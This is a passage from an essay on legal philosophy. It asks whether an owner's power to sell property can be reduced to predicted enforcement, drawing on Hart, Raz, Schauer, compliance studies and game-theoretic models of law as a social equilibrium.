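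The reductionist does better to explain all the positions together. The clerk, the board, the judges and the sheriff each respond to what the others do. An observer could describe that pattern without first calling anyone an official, and could then say that the officials are the people who occupy certain positions in it. This isn't circular, and Hart can't easily object, because his own theory also starts from a practice.

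Kramer discusses a puzzle of Shapiro's about how legal authority begins. A body can make law only if some rule gives it the power to, but it seems that such a rule can exist only if a body that already had that power made it. Hart rejected the second claim, because he thought the first rules of a legal system can grow out of a practice among people who had no authority when the practice began.

Hart described how a court can gain a power by successfully claiming it, even inside a working legal system. Before *Rex v. Taylor*, it may have seemed unclear whether England's Court of Criminal Appeal could depart from its own precedents in cases about a person's liberty. The court ruled that it could, and later courts followed the ruling as law. People may say afterwards that the court always had this power, but Hart thought it could be more honest to call the ruling a successful bid for power.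 He wrote of such cases that "all that succeeds is success". This supports the reductionist, but the success consisted in other lawyers and judges coming to accept the ruling, which the court had no means of forcing them to do. So the argument defeats a reduction that takes courts for granted, but not one that explains courts and boat owners together, provided that it includes what people accept.

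### Were the realists defining law?

Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher, has argued since the 1990s that objections like these don't apply to the American realists. In work such as *Rethinking Legal Realism* (1997), he reads them as trying to explain why courts decide as they do, rather than what law is. On his reading, they were mainly interested in disputed cases where the statutes and precedents would support more than one result. Anyone who says a case is open in this way must already have some way of telling which statutes and precedents are law, so the realists would be relying on a theory like Hart's.

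Hart came close to agreeing, writing that scepticism about rules deserves serious attention only as a theory of how they function in judicial decisions. Even there he thought the sceptics expected too much of rules. A man who promises to visit a friend but has to stay with someone dangerously ill has a good excuse, but there is still a rule about keeping promises. Hart also didn't think it mattered that judges often decide by intuition. A chess player moves his bishop without reciting the rule, and shows that he accepts it by citing it when challenged and complaining when others break it. A judge might instead follow a hunch and then search the books for a rule to justify it. Hart admitted that some do and thought it clear that most don't, but he offered no evidence on how many.

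Leiter's reading fits Llewellyn in 1940, when he distinguished a rule from the behaviour of those who use it. It is harder to apply to Corbin, who explained what it means to say that a legal relation exists, or to the early Frank, who defined law and later apologised for the definition.

### Shapiro's three objections to sanction theories

Shapiro draws three objections out of Hart's work, aimed at everyone who had put sanctions at the centre of law.

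1. These theories overlook one of the motives people have for obeying, which is that the rules require it.
2. They can't explain how a legal system exists at all, since that takes officials who accept a rule of recognition.
3. Most of them make legal thought unintelligible, because nobody can coherently think of a mere habit or threat as giving someone the right to rule.

The first point is a weak objection to the reduction of powers, because a theory can be right about what a sale is without explaining why people respect sales.

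Shapiro supports the third objection by asking how things would seem to people who obeyed merely out of habit. Saying "um" is a habit, and hardly anyone reproaches herself for saying it less often than usual. If the harbour's people obeyed the board only out of habit, they couldn't think of the board as *entitled* to make rules, or of an owner as entitled to sell. This is an objection to Austin and Holmes but not, as Shapiro says, to Kelsen, because Kelsen's laws are norms from the start. A reductionist might also accept that people think in terms of entitlement but say, as Hägerström did, that they are mistaken.

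The second objection matters most, and it depends on a fine distinction. Shapiro allows that a judge may accept the law for the sake of her pay, and a bad man on the bench would apply it for the same reason. But she is disposed to use the rules to judge her own work and other people's, while he is disposed to ignore them whenever he safely can. Wages and the fear of dismissal may sustain the whole system, as a reductionist may argue, but that is a claim about what *causes* the judges to accept the rules. If they stopped accepting the rules and merely feared dismissal, somebody else would have to know the rules and care about them in order to decide whom to dismiss.

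### Whether acceptance gives anyone a reason

Kaplan (2017), in *Attitude and the Normativity of Law*, looks more closely at the attitude itself, using the example of eating cereal. Most people eat cereal with milk and a spoon. If someone pours orange juice on her cereal, others find it unusual, but if she scoops it up by hand, they think she has done something she shouldn't. They take the internal point of view only towards using a spoon. If enough people took the same attitude towards using milk, there would be a rule about that as well.

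Kaplan uses this to answer critics who think that acceptance must be partly moral. Neil MacCormick and the philosopher Richard Holton thought that accepting a rule involves believing there are reasons *in favour of* it, and they doubted that non-moral reasons would be enough. Kaplan thinks this has the relation backwards, because someone who accepts a rule treats it as a *source* of reasons for and against particular acts. A boxer can think that he mustn't kick without having any view on whether boxing is a better sport than kickboxing, or whether there are moral reasons for a rule against kicks. Likewise, a clerk can treat a signed deed as a reason to change the register without asking whether the sales law is a good one.

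Several philosophers have objected to this gap in Hart's account. Perry complains that Hart, like Austin, doesn't take the normativity of law seriously enough. Jules Coleman and Leiter, in a passage that Shapiro quotes, argue that a rule can't give people reasons just because most of them treat it as giving reasons. Imagine a harbour whose officials accept a rule that any citizen can become the owner of a foreigner's boat by signing a form. They apply it faithfully and correct each other's mistakes. On Hart's account, the citizens have a legal power, and a foreigner whose boat they take has lost his legal right to it. But apart from what the officials will do to him if he refuses, he may have no good reason to hand it over, even though they believe he must.

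Shapiro answers that Hart wanted to explain how people can think and talk as they do about rights and duties, not to show that law gives them genuine reasons. Kaplan reaches a similar result by using a weaker notion of normativity. On his view, law is normative in the same way as boxing and table manners, because it consists of rules and not mere regularities. Hart can explain this kind of normativity, but Austin can't, because his theory has only habits and threats to work with. The comparison with games doesn't mean that a thief can escape the rules by rejecting them, since spreading butter with the wrong end of a fork is bad manners even for someone who has never heard of the rule.

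Officials' acceptance can still give people reasons indirectly. Kaplan discusses the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's view that where men customarily take off their hats in church, they ought to do so because keeping them on gives offence, and people already have a duty not to offend. In the ordinary harbour, a buyer has paid for his boat in reliance on the rules of sale, so taking it would cheat him. The reason not to cheat him comes from morality, and the rules only affect what counts as cheating. The foreigner's case shows that a legal power can exist without this moral support.

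Hart could leave that question to moral philosophers because he explained rules in terms of ordinary facts. Shapiro reads him as saying that a social rule is a social practice, made up of what people do and their attitudes to it. Kramer denies that Hart went that far, and cites passages in which practices *underlie* rules. *Practice and Theory in The Concept of Law* reports both readings, along with the critics' objection that our duties can go beyond our practices. On either reading, a harbour's first legal rules come from the practices of the people in it, and nobody has to believe in anything like Hägerström's supernatural bonds.

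It is harder to say what people are doing when they *state* a rule. Shapiro thinks that for Hart, someone who says "this deed is valid" expresses acceptance of the rule of recognition, much as an umpire does by calling "out" in cricket, and doesn't state a fact that could be true or false. This seems to fit badly with the scorer, whose rulings could be mistaken. According to Zipursky, Perry would rather treat the internal point of view as a belief, which can be true or false. Shapiro thinks one can reject the sanction theories without settling this question.

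On Hart's account, whether the owner can sell her boat depends on which test of a valid sale the officials accept and whether her signature would pass it. Both are facts about the world, though neither is a fact about force, and the dispute about measurement depends on them. An instrument that recorded only the movements of boats and sheriffs would be like the observer at the traffic light, and it would fail to detect a forgery that fooled everyone. An instrument that also recorded what the officials accept and who really signed could distinguish the owner from the forger. It still couldn't show whether anyone had a good reason to respect the sale. That would be a defect only if a normative power has to change what people ought to do, and not just what the harbour's rules require of them.

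## Powers without enforcement: Raz, Schauer and the evidence on compliance (1972 to the present)

On Hart's account, an owner can sell her boat because officials accept a rule that lets her. His former student Joseph Raz wanted to know how such an ability differs from all the other ways people change their rights and duties, and he wanted an answer that also covered abilities that don't involve officials, such as the ability to promise. In *Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers* (MacCormick and Raz 1972), a debate about what makes a promise binding, Raz set two conditions. An act exercises a normative power only if it changes the norms that apply to people "normatively, not causally", and only if it has this effect for the right kind of reason. Murphy quotes a simpler version of the second condition from Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), which says the reason for recognising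 the change must be that it is desirable for people to be able to make it by acting in that way if they want to.

The first condition depends on the difference between an act's result and its consequences. Suppose a man turns on a light and John wakes up. John's waking is a consequence of turning on the light, since he might have slept through it. But it is the *result* of waking John, because nobody can wake John without his waking up. Raz thought that bullying someone into a promise is like turning on the light. The bully causes a new obligation to exist, but only the other person's promise creates it. Similarly, a man may be able to talk his wife into giving away everything she owns, but the power to give it away is hers.

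This deals with the bribery case that caused trouble for Corbin's definition. A man who pays a judge to award him a boat causes her ruling, but the law gives effect to the ruling, not to the payment. The forger's deed has no legal effect and only influences what the clerk does next. But someone who watches only the order of events will miss the difference between the owner's signature and the briber's payment, since a ruling and a visit from the sheriff can follow either.

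Assault meets the first condition, because hitting someone itself creates a duty to compensate them. It fails the second, because nobody thinks it useful for people to be able to take on such duties by hitting each other.

Raz rejected an easier test, based on whether the person *meant* to change her legal position, because some people commit crimes in order to go to prison and others make contracts without realising it. His own test is based on the type of act, which explains why people exercise so many powers by signing something. Signing a deed does almost nothing for the owner except sell the boat, so she has hardly any other reason to sign it or to avoid signing it.

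The two versions of the second condition don't quite match. In 1972 Raz listed the thief who can pass good title in an open market as someone with a power but no right to use it. His wording at the time fits the thief well enough, because people standardly sell things in order to transfer them. The 1975 wording fits less well, because a law that protects the thief's buyer presumably does so because shoppers can't investigate every stall, not because it is desirable for thieves to be able to sell stolen goods. Raz could say that the power to sell in general is desirable, but then the reason for recognising this particular sale is no longer part of the test.

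For legal powers, the reasons that count are the law's own, and a legislature's reasons can be bad. So someone who explains powers by what officials do and think can accept Raz's definition in the harbour case, if he includes the officials' reasons. He also gets some support from Raz's view that a legal power needs no earlier rule behind it. In Israel's declaration of independence, the People's Council gave itself unlimited power to legislate, although no law had given the Council any powers before. Murphy thinks a basic norm that the legal community simply accepted would explain the case. On either view, the Council's power depended on whether other people went along with it.

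In the same exchange MacCormick suggested that all rules conferring powers may really be conditional duties, and that Kelsen "may not have been so far wrong after all". Raz agreed that one could describe an entire legal system by listing the duties of its courts, but objected that such a list divides the law up badly. The rule "If someone makes a promise in a deed, the courts must enforce it when the promisee asks" combines one person's power to bind himself, another's power to claim, and part of the courts' general duty to enforce claims of every kind. Separate rules are simpler, and they show that the same duty of the courts applies to sales, wills and promises alike. Like Hart's objection to Kelsen, this shows that the restatement is unhelpful, but not that it leaves anything out.

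### Promises that nobody enforces

Suppose the owner of the boat promises a dying friend, with no one else in the room, that she will scatter his ashes at sea. No court will ever hear of it. If she is still bound by the promise, then a normative power can exist without officials, and anyone who reduces such powers to predictions must find something other than official enforcement to predict. The obvious candidate is reputation, since her promise changes what the neighbours will think of her if she doesn't scatter the ashes.

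But the neighbours don't know about the promise, and the only person who could tell them is dead. The forecaster can say that they would blame her if they knew she had promised, but the promise is what he was trying to explain. She could also be blamed without having promised anything. If a greedy cousin falsely tells people that she promised him the boat, she will lose her good name by keeping the boat. The cousin has falsified her reputation, as the forger falsified the harbour register. People also lose their good names through cowardice and bad temper, so the forecaster would still need a way to distinguish broken promises from other things people disapprove of.

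Consent raises a similar problem, except that it removes a duty instead of creating one. Suppose one owner tells her neighbour that he may take her boat out on Sundays. Another owner has never said this to her neighbour, but everyone knows she is too timid to complain. Neither neighbour will face a lawsuit or a harsh word for taking the boat, yet only the first has permission. Hidden resentment would not reliably distinguish the two cases, since people often resent lending things they agreed to lend.

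Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers*, holds that people can create reasons by willing them, without communicating. If Chang is right, people may be able to use a power without leaving anything for others to notice or punish. This claim is much more contested than the claim that promises bind, but the argument against reducing powers to predicted blame doesn't depend on it.

MacCormick himself thought that promises bind without any rule or power behind them. In one of his examples, a swimmer named Jones is about to be cut off by the tide when a man on the cliff, Macdonald, lowers a rope. Jones waits for it and loses his only chance to run for safety. Macdonald now has to hold on, because he has led Jones to stake his life on the rope. MacCormick thought promising works in the same way, since a promise is an invitation to rely on the speaker. He supported this with *Inwards v. Baker* (1965),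 in which a father had encouraged his son to build a bungalow on the father's land. The father never transferred the land, and after his death the trustees of his will tried to evict the son. The Court of Appeal refused to let them, because the father had encouraged the son to believe he could stay, and the son had spent money and effort relying on that belief.

Unlike a seller, the father in this case used no power to transfer land, but his successors were bound anyway. It isn't clear that promises work like this. Raz pointed out that a person can make a private vow on which nobody relies. In Murphy's example, two farmers agree on Sunday that Kurt will help Bert with his harvest on Monday and that Bert will help Kurt on Tuesday. That evening Kurt learns that his nephew can help him instead, and he calls off the deal. Bert hasn't relied on it and is no worse off than he was that morning.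 On MacCormick's account Kurt owes him nothing, but most people think a promise binds from the moment someone makes it.

Raz thought so too, explaining that it is desirable for people to be able to bind themselves. For moral powers, which don't rest on any institution's rules, he took this to be enough to show that the power exists. Donald Regan had objected that "it would be good if it were so, therefore it is so" is a bad argument, and Murphy agrees. Raz replied, using charity as his example, that if people had a duty to give, they would give, and since it is good that they give, it is right to conclude that they have the duty. But as Murphy says, people give because they believe they have a duty, and they can believe it whether or not it is true. Murphy also thinks nothing about Bert and Kurt makes it desirable to hold Kurt to the deal. The benefit comes from a general practice of keeping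 promises, so Murphy, following David Hume, concludes that the power to promise depends on that practice.

Murphy seems right that Raz needs a further argument. If so, the power to promise rests on what people do and accept, even though no official takes part, and a reduction of Hart's kind remains possible. The power still doesn't reduce to a prediction of blame, because the practice's rule that people should keep their promises applies to the ashes in the cupboard even if nobody ever opens the cupboard.

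### A harbour of angels

Raz disagreed with James Madison's claim that if men were angels, "no government would be necessary". He imagined a society of rational beings who have more than enough reason to obey the law whatever the penalties. Lukina explains in *Angels, Demons, Us* that these beings pursue their own interests when they think it right to do so, and can get their facts wrong. They would disagree about values and policies, so they would need a legislature. They would also disagree about what its rules meant, and the rules would leave some questions open, so they would need courts. They would have accidents, so they would need rules about who pays for the damage. But they could do without police and prisons. Lukina finds a forerunner in Thomas Aquinas, who thought that even angels need guidance from other angels who understand more.

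Suppose these angels have a harbour with a rule that if a boat is sold twice, the first sale counts. An owner asks two agents to find a buyer for her boat, and on the same morning each agent sells it to a different angel. Both buyers have paid and want to do the right thing, but neither can tell whose boat it is. The court works out which sale came first, and the other buyer gives up the boat. Another angel sells a boat that she honestly believes she has inherited, but her sale is void because a later will turns up that leaves the boat to her brother. Sales can therefore be valid or void even where everyone is honest and nobody enforces the rules.

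If a power to sell were a matter of expected force, these angels couldn't have one. But a theory based on predicted official behaviour still works here. The court *would* name the first buyer if asked, and everybody would act on its answer, so Corbin's condition still picks out the sale, with the court's announcement as the official response. Reductionists usually combine official behaviour with force, and the example of the angels is an objection only to including force.

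Even that conclusion has its critics, who doubt that an example about angels shows much about human law. Raz said that a legal system without coercion is "humanly impossible but logically possible". The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni gives an example about human beings. A terrorist attack disarms the police and army of a just state for several years. Crime increases, but most people still obey the law out of solidarity, and they continue to make wills, sign contracts and transfer property. Nobody can force a thief to give back a boat. If powers consisted in expected force, every owner would have lost the power to sell on the day of the attack, even though sales continued and the courts still decided who owned what.

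Lukina also considers the opposite case, a society of demons. She argues that demons would want rules too, partly to coordinate and partly to escape situations in which each does best by cheating but all end up worse off if everyone cheats. Like angels, demons need to know which rule is in force, but they also need a reason to follow it.

### Central without being necessary

Frederick Schauer accepts most of this but thinks philosophers have made too much of it. His book *The Force of Law* (2015) allows that law without coercion is possible. According to Greenberg's *How to Explain Things with Force*, Schauer also accepts that the model of commands backed by threats describes powers poorly, and that legal obligations can exist without sanctions. But he denies that a theory of law should discuss only what every possible legal system must have. In a passage quoted in New Rambler Review's *Coercion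 and the Law*, he says coercion may be to law "what flying is to birds". Some birds can't fly, but it would be strange to leave flight out of a book on birds.

Schauer's comparison of coercion in law to flight in birds is fair, but it gives the reduction little support. Although most birds fly, flying isn't what makes them birds, and an ostrich is as much a bird as a swallow is. If coercion is central to law in this sense, it may be a good sign that a legal power is present, at least where courts and sheriffs do their jobs. That supports the weakest form of the reduction, the claim that powers track enforcement. It doesn't support the claim that powers *are* enforcement, which Schauer doesn't make.

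Relying on force to identify law also makes it hard to say which institutions have law. Schauer is cautiously willing to count the Mafia and the American Contract Bridge League. *The Place of Force in General Jurisprudence* (2016), a review of his book, objects that he can't distinguish law from other practices that use force. If a gang leader announces that a fishing boat now belongs to his nephew, and his men make sure the nephew keeps it, we can't tell from the force alone whether he has transferred the boat or helped to steal it.

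Green (2016), in *The forces of law*, replies to Schauer that the force of law consists of three things: the duties it imposes, the coercion it uses and the social power it exercises. A sale involves all three. It gives everyone except the buyer a duty to leave the boat alone, and it lets the buyer call on the sheriff. It also draws on the harbour office's influence over how people do business, which is why buyers ask to see the register and lenders won't lend without it. The three can exist separately. In the country with the disarmed police, the duties and the influence largely survive the loss of coercion.

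Green adds that nobody can say how much law depends on coercion without first explaining what coercion is. Schauer uses the word very broadly. According to the New Rambler Review, he counts rewards as well as punishments, and even locks on doors and bars on windows. On that usage, the owner's padlock is coercive, and so is the equally effective one that the thief fits after cutting hers off. Woodbury-Smith (2020), in *The Nature of Law and Potential Coercion*, describes a disagreement that is directly relevant to deeds. Some philosophers say that a man who grabs a woman's hand and drags it across the page to make her signature has coerced her. Others say that coercion requires her to have some choice left, as she would if he pointed a gun at her and told her to sign. The law has to decide whether fear invalidates her act only if she signs at gunpoint, because she does not act at all when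 he drags her hand.

Kenneth Himma defends a stronger claim than Schauer's, that the concept of a legal system requires it to *authorise* coercive enforcement of some of its rules. As Woodbury-Smith sets out his argument, the function of a legal system is to keep the peace, and because people are greedy and quarrelsome, it can't do this effectively unless it backs some rules with force. Every known clear example of law has done so. Himma isn't persuaded by the example of a society of angels because he sees no good reason to adopt a concept of law that departs from what we are like and what we do with law.

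Woodbury-Smith replies that this shows only what Hart had already granted, that given what human beings are like, their law needs force. A survey of known legal systems can't establish what any legal system must be like. She proposes instead that law is "coercion-apt", meaning that it can be reasonable to coerce people into complying with law, but not with morality. A coercion-apt system might have no sanctions at all. On this view, the sale of the boat differs from the promise about the ashes because the harbour could reasonably send a sheriff after the boat, even if it had no sheriff to send. Miotto (2021), in *Law and Coercion*, thinks the discussion is confused and needs sharper distinctions. A useful one here is between a system and a single rule. Himma's claim is about systems, so it could be true even if no force backed any particular power to sell. A harbour might satisfy it by authorising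 force against smugglers while leaving boat sales entirely to the good faith of buyers and sellers.

Both sides of this debate have appealed to what ordinary people would say. Raz thought everyone would recognise the angels' system as law, and critics replied that the ordinary person would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Jurisprudence* mentions Raz's appeal to a shared intuition as one that deserves an empirical test. In *Law, Coercion and Folk Intuitions*, Miotto, Almeida and Struchiner (2023) noted that the critics had never systematically asked people for their views, and ran five studies on how people connect law with coercion.

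Such studies bear on the claim about meaning. If most people refused to call the angels' system law, that would be evidence that the meaning of "law" includes the idea of force. It wouldn't show that an owner's power consists in force, just as a poll in which most people called whales fish wouldn't show that whales are fish. It would be more relevant to ask whether a buyer owns a boat if an angel has signed the deed but nobody could ever be made to respect it. Someone might deny that the angels have law and still answer yes.

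### What studies of obedience measure

Schauer also argues from what people do. He takes Hart's "puzzled man" to stand for people who obey the law because it is the law, and he points out that Hart offered no evidence that many such people exist.

The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). Tyler's team interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought they were to get caught, whether they thought such acts were wrong, and what they thought of the police and the courts. The second interview let Tyler check whether people who changed their minds about the authorities also changed their behaviour. He found that people's moral views best explained whether they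 kept the law, and that the fear of punishment mattered much less. People who thought the authorities legitimate also said they broke the law less often, though all these findings depend on what people were willing to admit by telephone.

Schauer's main objection is that obeying the law is different from acting consistently with it. Most people wouldn't steal a boat even if the law allowed it, so their leaving boats alone doesn't show that the law influences them. His much stricter test is whether someone who has decided what to do, after considering everything except the law, changes her mind when the law tells her to do something else and she runs no risk of punishment.

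Few studies have tested this. Schauer relies on one in which people considered a teacher who has to mark papers without knowing whose they are, when following that rule would produce an injustice. People favoured following rules in the abstract but preferred the good outcome in this case. The New Rambler Review points out that the participants were rating how appropriate it was for a teacher to break the rule, not saying what they would do themselves, and that a school rule isn't a law. In a related study, lawyers judged the same breach most harshly when the rule was mandatory, less harshly when teachers could opt out, and least harshly when the rule was only advice. The more the rule resembled a law, the more its being a rule seemed to matter to them.

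Schauer has more evidence from cases where enforcement is weak. People often fail to turn up for jury duty, license their pets or pay their fares. In the United States, about half of the income that employers neither withhold tax from nor report goes undeclared. According to the same review, this last figure is also awkward for Schauer, because hiding income is a crime with serious penalties that evidently don't prevent it. People probably respond to the chance of getting caught, not to the penalty in the statute. A field experiment in Denmark supports this. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) studied more than 40,000 taxpayers, a randomly chosen half of whom the tax office audited thoroughly. They found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks had already reported, and a good deal on income that only the taxpayer knew about. Letters threatening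 an audit led people to declare more of the second kind.

Tax is a hard case for the puzzled man, because nearly everyone would like to pay less. *Procedural Justice and Legal Compliance* (2017), Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep's review of the evidence on legitimacy, found that people who think the police are legitimate tend to obey the law more, but that little of the research shows that this belief causes them to obey. A second interview can't fully fix that weakness.

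Greenberg objects more convincingly that Schauer's test overlooks one of the main ways law affects people. Schauer assumes that if someone acts for moral reasons, the law hasn't influenced her. But law can change what people morally ought to do, for example by changing what is fair, even when they don't obey it for its own sake and it doesn't threaten them. Suppose an honest neighbour thinks it wrong to use other people's boats without asking. When a boat is sold, she stops asking the old owner and asks the buyer instead. Her morals haven't changed, and no one has threatened her, but the deed of sale has changed whom she asks. On Schauer's test, her behaviour would count as evidence that the law makes no difference, because she is doing what she thinks right.

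The studies also measure compliance with duties, but a power isn't something people comply with, and an owner who never sells her boat hasn't disobeyed anything. The studies can show why other people respect a sale once she has made it, but two harbours with the same rules and the same valid sales could differ greatly in how people treat those sales. Hart's theory also doesn't need many puzzled men among the public, since officials are the ones who have to accept the tests of what counts as law. Schauer's evidence that judges and jurors often decide according to their policy preferences is therefore a more serious threat to Hart than the evidence about pet licences. If judges did this with ordinary deeds, the harbour's rule on deeds would be in doubt. But cases that reach a judge are often the ones where the law is least clear, so they are a poor guide to what happens with deeds that nobody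 disputes.

Motives do matter to anyone who hopes to detect powers by watching for force. Suppose that in one year a hundred owners sell their boats and take the money. Ninety hand over the boat because they think it only fair, and ten refuse. The sheriff recovers one in ten of the withheld boats, so 91 buyers get their boats, one of them by force. Some years later people are less scrupulous, and only fifty of a hundred sellers hand over the boat willingly. The sheriff still recovers one in ten of the rest, so 55 buyers get their boats, five of them by force. An observer who counted seizures would find five times as much force behind sales as before, and one who counted deliveries would find sales much less effective. In both years, though, all hundred owners had the power to sell and used it.

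## Legal power as a social equilibrium (1990s to the present)

Someone who buys a boat relies on the harbour guard to stop the seller from sailing away in it. But the guard is a person too, and he needs a reason to step in. Perhaps his captain will punish him if he doesn't, but the captain also needs a reason. The mailing-list post *Do people know Kaushik Basu's theory of law as focal point?* quotes the economist Herbert Gintis, who describes the same chain of enforcers for speeding tickets. Kelsen's attempt to define duties by sanctions led to a similar chain, which he had to end with an official who may act but has no duty to.

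Since the 1990s, game theorists have offered a different answer, explaining everyone's behaviour together. A pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium if no one would gain by changing only their own part in it while the others kept to theirs. If guards, captains and judges are in equilibrium, no final enforcer is needed, because each does best by playing his part as long as the rest play theirs. This is probably the strongest modern form of the reduction. It also avoids Hart's objection that courts presuppose legal powers, since nobody has to count as an official before the analysis begins.

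### Laws that change no payoffs

In *Laws and Authority*, first drafted in 1998, Mailath, Morris and Postlewaite (2016) start from what they call the Game of Life. Its players are all present and future people, each of whom can do anything physically possible, and physics determines the outcome of their actions. If enough strong people try to lock a man up, they will succeed, whether or not a statute tells them to. A judge can order him to prison without any statute, and the jailer can obey or refuse.

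If people care only about physical outcomes and a new statute tells them nothing new about the world, it doesn't change what they can do, what their actions would lead to or what they want. The game therefore has the same equilibria whatever the legislature enacts. Mailath and colleagues give the example of a law that makes everyone pay 12.27 percent of their income in tax. If tax officers, judges and jailers all behaved as though this law existed, people would pay, and nobody would gain by being the only one to act differently. A statute can still change what people expect of each other, and so which equilibrium they play. Game theorists call a message like this "cheap talk" because it doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs.

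Basu (2018) makes the same argument in *The republic of beliefs* and calls it the "ink on paper" critique. Economists used to say that a law works by changing payoffs. Basu illustrates this with two people who can each cooperate or cheat. They get 7 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, he gets 8 and the other gets 1. Each person therefore does better by cheating, whatever the other does. A fine of 2 for cheating would make cooperating the better choice, but a law is only ink on paper, and someone has to collect the fine. Basu therefore adds a third player, whom we can think of as a police officer.

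| | Officer ignores cheating | Officer fines cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 7 each; officer 0 | 7 each; officer 1 |
| One cheats | Cheat 8, other 1; officer 2 | Cheat 6, other 1; officer 1 |
| Both cheat | 2 each; officer 2 | 0 each; officer 1 |

This game has one equilibrium in which both people cheat and the officer ignores it, and another in which both cooperate and the officer would fine anyone who cheated. A new law can move people from the first equilibrium to the second without changing any of the payoffs in the table.

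In this example, however, cooperation lasts only because the officer has to choose before he sees what the others do. Once someone has cheated, he gets 2 for ignoring it and only 1 for imposing the fine, so if he could wait, he would ignore the cheating, and the others would know it. An equilibrium theory of law therefore needs enforcers who still want to enforce after the offence.

### The guard and the bystander

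Suppose the owner of a boat and a man who says he has bought it are both trying to board. A guard and a fisherman nearby are each about to help one of the two. If they help the same person, the dispute ends quickly, but if they help different people, they end up fighting each other, which both would hate. The guard is fond of the owner, and the fisherman likes the buyer. The guard's payoff comes first in each box.

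| | Fisherman backs the owner | Fisherman backs the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| **Guard backs the owner** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Guard backs the buyer** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both men back the owner, the guard gets 3 and the fisherman gets 2. If both back the buyer, the guard gets 2 and the fisherman gets 3. In either case, a man who switched sides alone would get 0, so both patterns are equilibria. In a third equilibrium they choose at random and end up on opposite sides 13 times in 25. Unlike Basu's officer, neither man is tempted to hold back when it is time to act, because each wants to be on the winning side.

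What the guard does depends on what he expects. If he thinks the fisherman will back the buyer with probability *p*, backing the buyer is worth 2*p* to him and backing the owner is worth 3(1 − *p*). He therefore backs the buyer when

**2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 3/5.**

By the same reasoning, the fisherman backs the buyer if he thinks the chance that the guard will do so is above 2/5.

Suppose that people in this harbour have always backed an owner until she signs a deed of sale, and the buyer from then on. Each man is then nearly certain that the other will back the owner before she signs and the buyer afterwards. Her signature moves play from the top left box to the bottom right one without changing the payoffs or making anyone stronger. The guard now helps the buyer, though he would rather have helped the seller.

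Her power to sell, on this account, consists in the strategies of the people whose support matters. They will switch from her to the buyer if she signs, and they won't switch if the thief does. Mailath and colleagues give a general definition. Let *α*ᵢ be person *i*'s strategy, which settles what he does given his private information *s*ᵢ and the messages that everyone sends. Person *k* has authority over a set of outcomes if, for every outcome *a* in the set, there is a message *m*ₖ such that

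***α*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *m*ₖ and any messages from the others) = *a*ᵢ, for every person *i* and all private information.**

The owner has authority over the outcome in which both men back her and the one in which both back the buyer, but not over the one in which they fight. The definition closely resembles the condition drawn from Corbin, except that it refers to everyone's behaviour rather than the officials' responses.

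Nothing in the payoffs explains why the owner's signature matters and the fishmonger's doesn't. Mailath and colleagues imagine three friends who each have a favourite restaurant but want above all to eat together. The group could follow any one friend's suggestions, and each arrangement would be an equilibrium. Likewise, only the harbour's history explains why the guard and the fisherman look for the owner's name on the deed.

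Some experimental evidence suggests that messages can work this way. In *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, McAdams and Nadler had people play a game in which the two players' interests conflict but both need to avoid a clash. When a message from a third party highlighted one of the equilibria, players tended to end up there, even if they knew a random mechanical process had chosen the message. So a message can influence behavior without a threat behind it or respect for its sender.

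The experiment also suggests that the definition of authority is too broad to define legal power, because a random device can't sell a boat, however reliably people follow it. Mailath and colleagues deliberately count a frail Mafia don as having authority. His henchman commits a murder because he expects the rest of the gang to kill him if he refuses. If the don, like the gang leader with the nephew, gave away someone else's boat, a reductionist would need something besides people's responses, such as Hart's test of what officials accept as law, to distinguish this from a sale.

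### Punishment without a sheriff

Helping to enforce a rule often means giving something up for no direct benefit. The legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast built a model in which people do it anyway, without a state. A seller deals repeatedly with two buyers and sometimes has a chance to cut corners. The buyers don't care about each other, and each has a private view of what counts as cheating. They can punish the seller only by not buying for a while. A joint boycott is enough to deter the seller, and the model leaves out weaker penalties.

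An institution with no force of its own, such as a merchants' guild or a council of village elders, publicly announces whether the seller's conduct was wrongful, so that the buyers know when to boycott together. Hadfield and Weingast argue that a buyer would join a boycott even when the seller has cheated only the other buyer, because if she didn't, the seller and the other buyer would conclude that the institution's standards no longer suited her. They would stop expecting joint boycotts, and the seller would be free to cheat her as well.

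Suppose one buyer makes an average profit of 20 a month on rope, even after the seller cheats her one month in five, costing her 100 each time. A month's boycott costs her that 20. If the elders condemn half of what she regards as cheating, keeping the threat of a boycott credible saves her 10 a month, and the boycott pays for itself in two months. If they condemn only one case in fifty, recovering the cost takes more than four years. So the standards have to suit both buyers reasonably well, and each buyer has to think the other is likely enough to take part. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the standards must be general, stable, impersonal and open to new kinds of complaint, which are features that legal philosophers associate with the rule of law.

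A harbour could work like this without a guard. An elder would announce whose boat is whose, and the fishermen would refuse to trade with anyone who kept another person's boat. An owner could still sell her boat, and her power to do so would depend on how people were disposed to behave, which is the other half of the reduction, rather than on physical force. But the elder, like Cohen's judge, can't decide whose boat it is by predicting the effects of his own announcement. The model also assumes that people listen to him and doesn't explain how that began.

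### Guards who care whose boat it is

The models so far leave out people who obey the law for its own sake. Mailath and colleagues acknowledge that passing a law might change what people want, for example by making them feel guilty about breaking it, but they set this aside. Robert Cooter takes up the possibility in *The Intrinsic Value of Obeying a Law* (2006), which considers the preference for obeying that distinguishes someone who accepts the rules from a bad man.

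We can add this to the harbour game by supposing that the guard would give up *d* units to side with whoever the deed favours. Once the owner has signed, *d* is added to the guard's payoff for backing the buyer, whatever the fisherman does. If *d* is 1, the guard needs to be only 2/5 confident of the fisherman's support, not 3/5. If *d* is more than 3, he backs the buyer even if he is sure that the fisherman will fight him. The signature then changes what the guard wants to do as well as coordinating the two men, so it is no longer cheap talk, and it is no longer an equilibrium for both men to keep backing the owner.

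In *Expressive Law and Economics*, Cooter adds that law can lead rational people to change their own preferences, because they sometimes gain by committing themselves to a value. For instance, a guard who really cares about deeds might earn more because merchants trust him with their boats.

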